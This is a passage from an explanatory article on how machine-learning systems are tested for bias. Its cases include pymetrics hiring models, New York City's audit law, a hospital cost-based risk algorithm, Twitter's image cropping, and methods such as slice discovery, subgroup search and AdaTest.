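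Lighthouse Reports also presents the outcome as partly inevitable, because reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The gap in the last row of the first table did grow after reweighting. But the theorem on conflicting measures shows only that certain gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ. Two unequal gaps can shrink together. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B need investigating. In A, a model flags 40 people who need investigating and 5 who don't. In B, it flags 16 who do and 24 who don't. The false positive rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, and 11% of flags in A are wrong, against 60% in B. If better data for group B reduce its wrong flags from 24 to 8, the false positive rates become equal and the gap in the share of wrong flags falls from 49 points to 22. Both gaps could close completely if,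 for example, the model also flagged only 10 people who need investigating in A and 5 who don't. But it would then find just 20% of the people who need investigating in A, against 80% in B.

### Four million job applications

The second, much larger case is pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model on at least 50 of the client's current employees, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it removed bias from each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules.

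*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from pymetrics, which could not veto the results. With all applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so every group passed the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion earlier.

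Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They recorded adverse impact when a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant after a correction for multiple testing.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
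| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the multiple-testing correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. With the correction, the share was 0.5% for white applicants and 1.75% for women as a whole. Black women had the largest share of applications going to positions with adverse impact against their own group, at 44%.

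At these positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group, a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations across 39,986 applications. These positions received about a quarter of all applications by Black applicants, so the gap averages about 7.5 points over all their applications. Taking 7.5 points off the white rate of 58.3% gives a ratio of 0.87, which still passes. In Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers illustrate pooling with opposite gaps in two kinds of job that cancel out. But few positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so dilution probably explains more of the pooled result than cancelling does.

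#### The audit that pymetrics passed

In 2020 a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' software with the company's cooperation. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the test that every model had to pass before launch. pymetrics ran the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each demographic group, and required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two thresholds.

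The auditors read the code and confirmed that it calculated the ratio correctly and that demographic data did not feed into training. They also tried to get a biased model past the check by feeding it manipulated data about a client's employees, but failed. They found that a second data scientist reviewed each model against a checklist of over 100 questions, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed. The company paid for the audit, but did so through a grant to the university and before it saw the findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (October 2025) cited the case as an example of accountable AI done well.

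The auditors verified a requirement about the bias group, so the 2026 results don't show that they were wrong. The people in that group came from the vendor's database, matched for language, device and sometimes region, and were not applicants for the job in question. This difference can matter a lot. In an invented example, a model recommends 70% of people who play cautiously and 30% of everyone else.

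| | White | Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious players in the test pool | 50% | 45% | |
| Recommended in the test pool | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Cautious players among one job's applicants | 80% | 30% | |
| Recommended for that job | 62% | 42% | 0.68 |

The model treats every individual identically in both rows of results. Only the applicants have changed.

Wilson and colleagues recognized this risk and wrote that they could not directly check whether the pool was representative. They were partly reassured by the company's promise to retest models annually on real applicants and retire those that failed, but they did not audit that process. Any problems the retesting found were found too late to affect the applications in the table.

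#### How far the result can be trusted

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and more than half of the positions had too few applicants known to be Black to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They surely undercounted the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Comparing each group with whichever group did best at a position also makes gaps more likely to appear by chance. That can't explain much of the adverse impact, though, because the same procedure flagged hardly any positions for white or Hispanic applicants.

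The study ends in 2022 and covers one vendor, whose games differ a lot from software that reads CVs. A recommendation did not guarantee a job offer, and clients used the scores in different ways. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could compare selection rates but not error rates. An employer might therefore be able to justify some of the gaps in selection rates.

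The researchers also report a pattern that testing a single model could not reveal. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, only 3% would have been. The researchers suggest that reliance on one vendor causes the same people to be rejected everywhere. They compare this with an experiment that sent fictitious CVs to 108 large American companies, where rejections were close to independent. But those CVs were designed to be equally appealing, whereas some real applicants are consistently weaker candidates than others. It is therefore still unclear how much of the pattern comes from relying on one vendor.

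### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. *The Rules of the City of New York* require the audit to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined.

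The rules set no minimum impact ratio. One of the city's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.58, and the employer may still use the tool, at least under this law.

The rules also allow auditors to pool records from different employers. In another worked example, a vendor gives the auditor records from several employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios from all of them. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from DCWP, the city department in charge, clarifies that several employers may rely on the same audit if each contributes any records it has. An audit of pymetrics that pooled records this way would have reported ratios of 0.90 or more by race and missed all 82 positions. The rules set a minimum, so an auditor may add a calculation for each position, which Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require.

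For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the impact ratio is 0.85 at the median but 0.66 for an employer who interviews only the top 5%.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools do, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

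The published audits are often hard to interpret. For 62% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool was for. The law lets auditors use test data when historical records are insufficient, but some auditors gave made-up applicants randomly generated scores, which can't reveal anything about the tool. In 83% of audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. About half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. If everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these people resemble the other applicants, the figure drops to 28%.

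### When the label is wrong

Tests that compare error rates need a correct answer for each case, unlike New York's audits and the pymetrics study, which didn't require knowing who was suited to a job. If the recorded answers are wrong in a way that differs by group, a model can pass these tests and still do serious harm.

The best-known case is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Cost data are easy to obtain, and sicker people generally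 cost more to treat.

However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program learned this pattern, so Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, and a test of calibration against the recorded label would have revealed few problems. But at the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that selecting equally sick patients would have raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 18% to 47%.

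Because race was not an input, an invariance test that changed only a patient's race would have found no difference. Testing on more held-out patients wouldn't have revealed the bias either, since their costs contain the same distortion. The researchers found the problem by comparing the number of chronic illnesses, a second measure of what the program was meant to address, across groups at equal scores. When they worked with the developer on a label that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

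Biased labels in hiring data can also hide discrimination. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from an experiment on age discrimination. Classifiers that looked unbiased on the usual measures had a gap of 10 percentage points once the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data. In some conditions, the measured discrimination reversed direction.

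### When equal scores mislead

Even when the labels are correct, a model can perform equally well across groups and still treat them unequally if their cases differ in kind. Suppose a model sorts job applications, some easy to judge and some hard.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy cases | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy on easy cases | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 70% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

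A model can be 5 points less accurate for women than for men on both easy and hard cases, yet show no gap in overall accuracy because more of the women's cases are easy. A model that is equally accurate for men and women on each kind of case can also show an overall gap if one group has more hard cases.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) draw causal diagrams of how group membership, features, outcomes and the selection of cases influence one another, and work out which performance measures should be equal across groups in each. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent a population with real disparities. Even the best possible model can have unequal error rates in such a population, and forcing those rates to match can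 make its predictions worse.

One remedy they suggest is to reweight the test results. In the table, giving women the same mix of cases as men yields 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 65%, or 75%, and the 5-point gap appears. Another is to check whether group membership still helps predict the outcome among people who are otherwise alike in the data. If it does, the model is missing something that matters for one of the groups.

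Both remedies depend on an assumption about causes. If women's applications were harder to judge because the employer's form had no place for part-time experience, adjusting for difficulty would remove from the test results the harm the tester was looking for. The tester has to decide which differences between groups the model's owner should be held responsible for, and can't determine this from the data.

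Test results are less reliable still when the cases in the data are not representative. Smart Check's training set contained only people whom someone had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had investigated non-Dutch applicants on weaker suspicions than Dutch ones, the innocent non-Dutch people in the data would differ from innocent non-Dutch applicants in general, and a false positive rate calculated from those files would not hold for all applicants. Pfohl and colleagues show that, with such data, comparing groups and testing whether group membership still matters both require explicit assumptions about how people came to be included.

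### Which failures could a better test have caught?

These failures have three causes, and a test before launch could have found some of them much more easily than others.

| Failure | Main cause | Check that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled figures hid gaps at single positions | Unit of analysis | Calculate the same ratio for each position |
| The health program ranked patients by cost | Label | Compare illness between groups at equal scores |
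| pymetrics models passed on past players but failed with some jobs' applicants | Shift | Score the first applicants for each job without acting on the scores |
| Smart Check's gaps reversed in the pilot | Probably shift, perhaps also labels or chance | Run the repaired model silently on new applications |

Using the wrong unit of analysis is the easiest mistake to correct, because the tester already has the data needed for the right calculation. Before launch, pymetrics tested each model separately, so this mistake does not explain why its models passed. The company pooled its results when it analysed them after launch, and this hid the gaps.

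To check a model's labels, someone has to doubt them and compare them with a second measure of what the model is supposed to achieve. The hospital already had such a measure in its records of chronic illness. For Smart Check, the city could have asked several investigators to judge the same files without seeing the applicant's nationality, and counted how often they disagreed.

Shift is harder to test for, because the tester needs data from the people the model will judge. A silent run provides that data without harming anyone. Amsterdam's pre-pilot was a good silent run because it exposed the first model's bias. The city could have run the reweighted model silently too, on fresh applications and with a random sample of unflagged people, and might well have seen the reversal before investigators contacted anyone.

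The number of applicants limits what a test can detect for a single job. Distinguishing a selection rate of 58% from one of 46%, which is just under four-fifths as high, takes about 270 people in each group. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and if 3.6% came from Black applicants, as in the data overall, that is 86. Detecting a gap of 29 points, as found at the worst positions, takes only about 40 people per group, so a silent run could have caught many gaps that large. Smaller gaps would have appeared only after launch. By the time of an annual retest, the model might already have screened most of the people who would ever apply for the job.

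## How are failures found that nobody thought to test for?

A tester who calculates an impact ratio for each job, or compares illness between groups at equal scores, already has an idea of where the model might fail. Requirement-based testing depends on such ideas because a requirement covers only the failures its author thought of.

A random held-out sample can contain failures that nobody imagined, but often too few of them to notice. If a fault affects 1 case in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 cases has about a 37% chance of missing it, since (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. A tester needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A single failure in that sample would lower the measured accuracy by about 0.003 percentage points and look like any other mistake.

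More common faults can also go unnoticed if nobody has labelled the people they affect. Suppose a hiring model misreads foreign date formats, which 100 of the 10,000 applicants in a sample use. The model misjudges 50 of these 100 applicants and 500 applicants overall, so its accuracy is 95%. To find the fault from these results, a tester would have to notice what 50 of the 500 misjudged applicants have in common, and the data set has no column for date formats.

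### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter introduced a new method for cropping photographs automatically, partly so that users could see more posts at a glance. A model trained on records of where people look scored each point in a picture for saliency, meaning how likely it was to attract attention. Twitter then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping model for bias before release. According to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), each trial placed two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the most salient point. Twitter ran 200 trials for each of four pairings: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. It found no racial or gender bias.

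In September 2020 Twitter users began posting counterexamples. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* mentions a picture of a Zoom call cropped to show a white man but not his Black colleague, and a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell cropped to show McConnell. One user pointed out at the time that a few striking pictures don't prove a systematic preference. Another ran 92 trials with standard portraits on a white background, and the model favoured the Black faces.

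Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, three researchers at Twitter, repeated the company's test on a larger scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected photographs of 2,788 Black and white celebrities and drew 10,000 random pairs for each combination of two groups. If the cropping model favored neither group, it would select each one half the time.

| Pair | Group the model favoured | How often |
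|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

Twitter had thought to test for race and sex, but its first test was too small to detect these gaps reliably. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If the model favored white faces 54% of the time in that test too, the company had only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

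The newer figures are also less certain than the 1-point margin given by Yee and colleagues suggests. That margin covers chance in how the photographs were paired, but not in which people were photographed, and only 213 of the pictures showed white women. A rough calculation based on the number of photographs gives margins of about 4.5 points for the comparison between women and 3 points for the one between men, so the 2-point gap between men could be due to chance.

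The researchers found some effects that nobody had thought to test for. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the model's preference for white men became a preference for Black men. Most of the celebrity pictures had dark backgrounds, so the model may have been responding to contrast. This would also explain the result on white backgrounds, though the researchers call it speculative.

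They also noticed that choosing the highest score makes even a tiny difference decisive. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49, the crop shows the first face to everyone who sees the picture.

The study's main conclusion is that even if every group won exactly half the time, a crop could still demean someone, depending on context that the model can't take into account. Leaving a Black person out of a picture of software engineers means something different from leaving them out of a picture of criminals. Users had also complained that the model focused on women's bodies. In a sample of 100 pictures of each sex, at most three crops per sex missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. But a viewer who sees a woman's body without her head doesn't know that the number caused the crop.

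Yee and colleagues therefore recommended replacing the automatic crop instead of adjusting it. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full on phones. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) concludes that people are the best judges of how to crop a picture. Testing whether the gap between groups was within a set tolerance would not have led to that conclusion, because such a test doesn't address whether to use a model at all.

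### Groups hidden inside a label

Sometimes the people a model serves badly don't belong to any group that the data set records. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues use "hidden stratification" to describe data with unrecognised subsets that affect how well a model works. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look quite different.

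Their most worrying example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Share of the model's positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
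| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data already had one, so the model could do well by detecting drains. It was much worse at finding untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. (The three AUCs don't quite fit together. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had compared both subsets with the same healthy X-rays, the overall figure would be about 0.91.)

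"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" discusses three ways to find subsets of cases on which a model performs poorly despite good overall results. One is to list the possible subsets in advance and label the test cases accordingly. This labeling showed that a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. Like a requirement, such a list can leave out something important, and new treatments can make it outdated.

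The second way is to look through the errors for patterns. A radiologist found the problem with drains this way, by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Nobody needs to predict the pattern, but the reviewer has to recognise it, and a rare subset may produce too few errors to stand out.

A third way is to have a program cluster cases that the model represents similarly, then compare error rates between clusters. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of patients in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on a set of bone X-rays, where the clusters hardly separated the subsets that the researchers already knew about.

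The problem persists in newer medical research. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a tool for finding subsets of data where a model fails, notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the information developers have recorded. Many methods for improving a model's results on its worst-performing group depend on someone having already identified that group.

### Algorithms that search for badly served groups

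Researchers have built more elaborate versions of this clustering, known as slice discovery. A slice is a set of cases with something in common, such as photographs taken in snow. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known methods, also called Domino. The method needs labelled test cases and the model's predictions for them, and works in three steps.

1. **Embed.** A separate program turns each image into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Domino uses programs such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions and puts images and words on the same map. A photograph of a snowy street thus lands near the word "snow".
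2. **Slice.** Domino looks for clusters of images that lie close together and on which the model tends to make the same kind of mistake.
3. **Describe.** Domino takes the average position of the images in a cluster, subtracts the average position of all images with the same label, and looks for the phrase that best matches the remainder. If every picture shows a car, the subtraction removes "car" and might leave "snow".

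For the second step, Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of a fixed number of slices. It adjusts its description of the slices to make the observed data as likely as possible, which means maximising the sum, over all images, of

log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(position | slice j) × P(true label | slice j)^γ × P(prediction | slice j)^γ

The number γ sets how much weight Domino gives to errors relative to appearance when it groups images. If γ is zero, Domino groups images that look similar and ignores errors. If γ is very large, it groups images with the same error even if they have nothing else in common.

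Domino's developers tested it on 1,235 cases they had created, in which they knew which slice the model handled badly. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked a feature that the model had learned to rely on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the right slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, the description it ranked first was correct in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

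Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security. They also warn that CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the web, may be worse at picking out groups that rarely appear there. This matters particularly for bias, because Domino could then miss people whom the tested model also serves badly.

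#### Do the slices help people find real failures?

Someone has to work out what the pictures in a slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed each of 15 computer-science students 12 sets of 20 photographs. The sets came from Domino, from another method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors. For each set, the student described a group of pictures on which the model might do badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

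The researchers then collected other pictures matching each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
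| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both tools did significantly better than random errors on the number of photographs that fitted, but only Domino's advantage in correct descriptions was statistically significant. The study was small, with 20 sets from each source, and the researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching pictures for the rest. It also covered objects such as trains and giraffes, so it doesn't show how well the tools find groups of people.

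Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the tools favour images the model gets wrong. They may select the few snowy photographs on which a model fails and leave out the many on which it succeeds, so the viewer wrongly blames snow. People also interpreted the same pictures differently, and all three viewers agreed on only a quarter of the slices.

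Slice discovery only suggests where a system may fail, so a tester has to check each suspected pattern on new cases. The cases that suggested a pattern can't confirm it, because a program that searches thousands of possible clusters will find some with many errors by chance.

More recent work uses language models for the sorting. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. One language model described the topic of each question, a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 400 groups, and another language model arranged these into broader categories. The chatbots ranked differently across categories, which the overall ranking didn't show. The researchers still had to move 13% of the groups by hand.

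### Passing on every trait and failing on combinations

Even when a data set records race, sex and age, the tester may not think of the right combination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that selects all Black men and all white women and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, these are its selection rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
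|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Like the earlier model that missed more qualified Black women and white men, this one passes when a tester checks race and sex separately. This is called "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that the totals look acceptable. It can happen unintentionally, because training a model to equalise rates for single traits does not require it to equalise them for combinations.

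A tester can check every combination of two traits, but 18 yes-or-no traits produce 2^18, or 262,144, full combinations, and about 387 million groups if a group can be defined by only some of the traits. The tester also can't require equal treatment for every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that a simple rule about protected traits can define.

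They measure unfairness to a group by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. A gap of 26 points for a tenth of the population counts as 0.026. With this weighting, the number of people needed for the test grows in proportion to the number of traits rather than the number of groups. But it also gives small groups little weight. If a model rejected everyone in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, that group's score could not exceed 0.001.

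The harder problem is computing time. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem, finding the simple rule that best predicts some labels when no rule predicts them perfectly. The two problems are linked because, if a rule based only on race, sex and age can predict whom the model selects, the people who satisfy the rule form a group with an unusual selection rate. Computer scientists have shown that this learning problem is intractable in the worst case, even for very simple kinds of rules, so no one should expect a fast method that always finds the worst-treated group.

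In practice, ordinary learning methods often find good rules, so an auditor can use them to search for groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues did this in a follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), on four data sets about crime, law students, school pupils and income. They trained models to have equal false positive rates across groups defined by a single trait. On every data set except the one about law students, these models still had considerably larger gaps between subgroups than models trained to treat subgroups equally.

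Closing the gaps raised the error rate more on some data sets than on others. On the crime data, where each case is an American community rather than an individual, the worst score fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the model's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. On the data about school pupils, the error rate rose by only about 2 percentage points.

The search can overlook a group that is worse off than any it reports. To check for this, the researchers limited the crime data to two traits and examined about 400 groups one by one. They found no large gap that the search had missed, but two traits are far easier to search than the full 18. They also measured everything on the training data, so some of the gaps may not persist in new cases.

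This method works only if the auditor knows everyone's traits, so it could not have found the patients without chest drains. The auditor may also be able to describe a badly treated group only by a formula, because each group consists of the people for whom some weighted sum of traits exceeds a limit.

### People who hunt for failures

People can spot a wrong answer quickly but are slow to invent new test cases. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, which leaves the inventing to a language model. The process goes like this:

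1. The tester starts a topic, such as immigration, with a few example sentences and the expected answers.
2. A language model reads about seven of the examples and writes 25 to 150 more.
3. The system under test processes all of them, and AdaTest puts the likeliest failures at the top.
4. The tester reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
5. The language model uses those as its next examples, so its suggestions move towards areas where the system fails.

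Ribeiro and Lundberg tried this on Microsoft's service for rating text as positive or negative, starting with sentences from CheckList, the fixed grid of tests described earlier. Those sentences had exposed no failures of this kind in commercial services. Within one round, AdaTest found that the service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. Later rounds found the same fault in sentences about surviving cancer, being hard of hearing and opening a homeless shelter, topics the original tests did not cover.

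In an experiment, ten people with experience in machine learning tested two systems on set topics, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Few testers would think to check for some of these failures. For example, one system correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but misclassified the same sentence in the present tense.

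The second experiment involved 24 Americans without a technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that a content-moderation model wrongly classed as toxic, and found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler tool. But they always used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain. When other people checked the statements, they approved twice as many when participants had written from their own political perspective as when they had written from the opposing one. This is a good reason to recruit testers from the groups that a model might harm.

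Both experiments gave people a topic to start from, so they show that AdaTest speeds up the search around a suspicion, but not how often it leads to a failure on a topic that nobody suggested. Because the cases are hand-picked, the number of failures doesn't show how common a fault is. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to images. The tester describes a group in words, and the program retrieves matching pictures from a huge public collection.

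#### Bounties and user reports

A company can also invite outsiders to look for harms and pay for the best findings, as software companies pay for reports of security holes. Twitter held an early bias bounty in August 2021, after publishing its cropping model, with a top prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces to raise their saliency scores and found that the model favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Twitter's published tests had not covered age or weight.

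Other outsiders can use published code in the same way. In *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, Anita Verő of Cambridge University tested whether the model was biased by social class by comparing pictures of cheap and expensive belongings from homes around the world. Verő found that the model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms.

These findings came too late to protect many users, because Twitter had already stopped using the model for most photographs on phones. The Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021) quotes the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who welcomed the opening of the algorithm but said companies also need internal teams to look for bias and harm.

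User reports cost a company almost nothing and can cover every situation in which people use a product. They worked for Twitter because anyone could upload two faces, see which one the crop showed and post the result. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't compare it with anyone else's. Complaints are therefore likely to reveal much less about hiring and welfare models, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model works equally well for everyone.

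No published study seems to have compared slice discovery, subgroup search, AdaTest and bounties on the same model. Their success rates come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't show which method a team should try first. The choice depends mostly on the data and people the team has. Subgroup search needs recorded traits, slice discovery needs labelled cases with enough errors to form a cluster, and AdaTest needs someone who can recognise a wrong answer.

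### From a discovered failure to a new requirement

Pilots and monitoring add cases that no tester chose. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, for example, showed that the gaps between groups had reversed. But pilots are usually too small to catch rare faults. A pilot with 1,600 applications has about a 15% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 1 in 10,000. At 100,000 decisions a day, a deployed system will produce about ten such cases, though someone still has to notice them.

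A monitoring team can track selection rates by group, but to find errors it also needs people to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including undisputed ones. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) argues that bias testing should continue for as long as a system is in use. Its survey of fairness research found that the field had concentrated on the model itself and neglected deployment and monitoring.

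Once a team has found a failure, it needs to find the cause, which is difficult. The same paper describes an exercise in which 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, tried to explain harms caused by such systems. One group blamed a child-welfare model's harm to Black families on a form that offered only the categories White, Black and Other, but those categories could not plausibly have caused it.

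Finding a remedy can also take longer than the model stays in use. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed to an outside investigation of its credit model. The investigators found a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then tested many combinations of features until they found a less discriminatory model. By then Upstart had updated the original. The company could have applied a requirement to every later version.

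The team writes that requirement by turning the discovery into a general statement with a pass mark. The radiologist's observation about missed patients could become "Among patients without a chest drain, the model may miss at most 10% of collapsed lungs." The team then has to label drains in the test data and collect X-rays from enough patients without drains to measure the rate. It should also confirm the problem on new X-rays before changing the model, because the original errors may have been a coincidence.

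Fixing one failure can cause another. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a model on the sentences about immigration that it had wrongly rated as negative. It then rated almost everything about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which it should have rated as negative. Another round of AdaTest exposed the new fault, and further training corrected it. Sentences used for training can no longer serve as tests, so the team needs new ones for each round.

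Tests written for one model can also find failures in another. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed tests on Microsoft's service and then ran them on Google's, where the tests for most topics found failures immediately. The immigration tests found none at first, but one more round of suggestions produced sentences that Google's service got wrong, such as "I am an immigrant myself".

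## Do these tests work on general-purpose language models?

A hiring model or a pedestrian detector does one job, so its tester can find out which people it will be used on and what counts as a mistake. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, might screen CVs for one customer and write bedtime stories for another, so the tester has no single population to draw a random sample from. Many requests, such as one for a bedtime story, also have no single right answer, so the tester can't calculate a false negative rate for them.

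### The requirement has to name a use

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, for a general-purpose model across all its uses. They divide the work between providers and deployers, much as the EU's AI Act does. Providers, the companies that make the model available, should study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Deployers, the companies that build the model into a product, should test it on the uses they have chosen.

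An employer that screens CVs with a language model is a deployer, and can write the same kind of requirement it would write for any other hiring model. It also has to keep the model version and the exact instructions fixed, because changing either can change the result. The model's provider can't write this requirement because it doesn't know the job or the applicants. It can only guess at likely uses and test those.

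*HALF* (2025) tests eight language models on 12 data sets chosen to resemble real uses. It weights the results by how much harm bias could do in each use, from 1 for mild harm, as in news summaries and general chatbots, to 3 for severe harm. The weights are sensible, but a weighted average can hide poor results in one use, just as overall accuracy can hide poor results for one group. An employer would therefore want to see the separate score for the use closest to its own.

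### Swapping names in a decision prompt

The usual bias test for decisions is an invariance test that changes only the name in a hiring or lending prompt and compares how often the model answers yes. Social scientists had already tested human employers this way. In a 2004 experiment described in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

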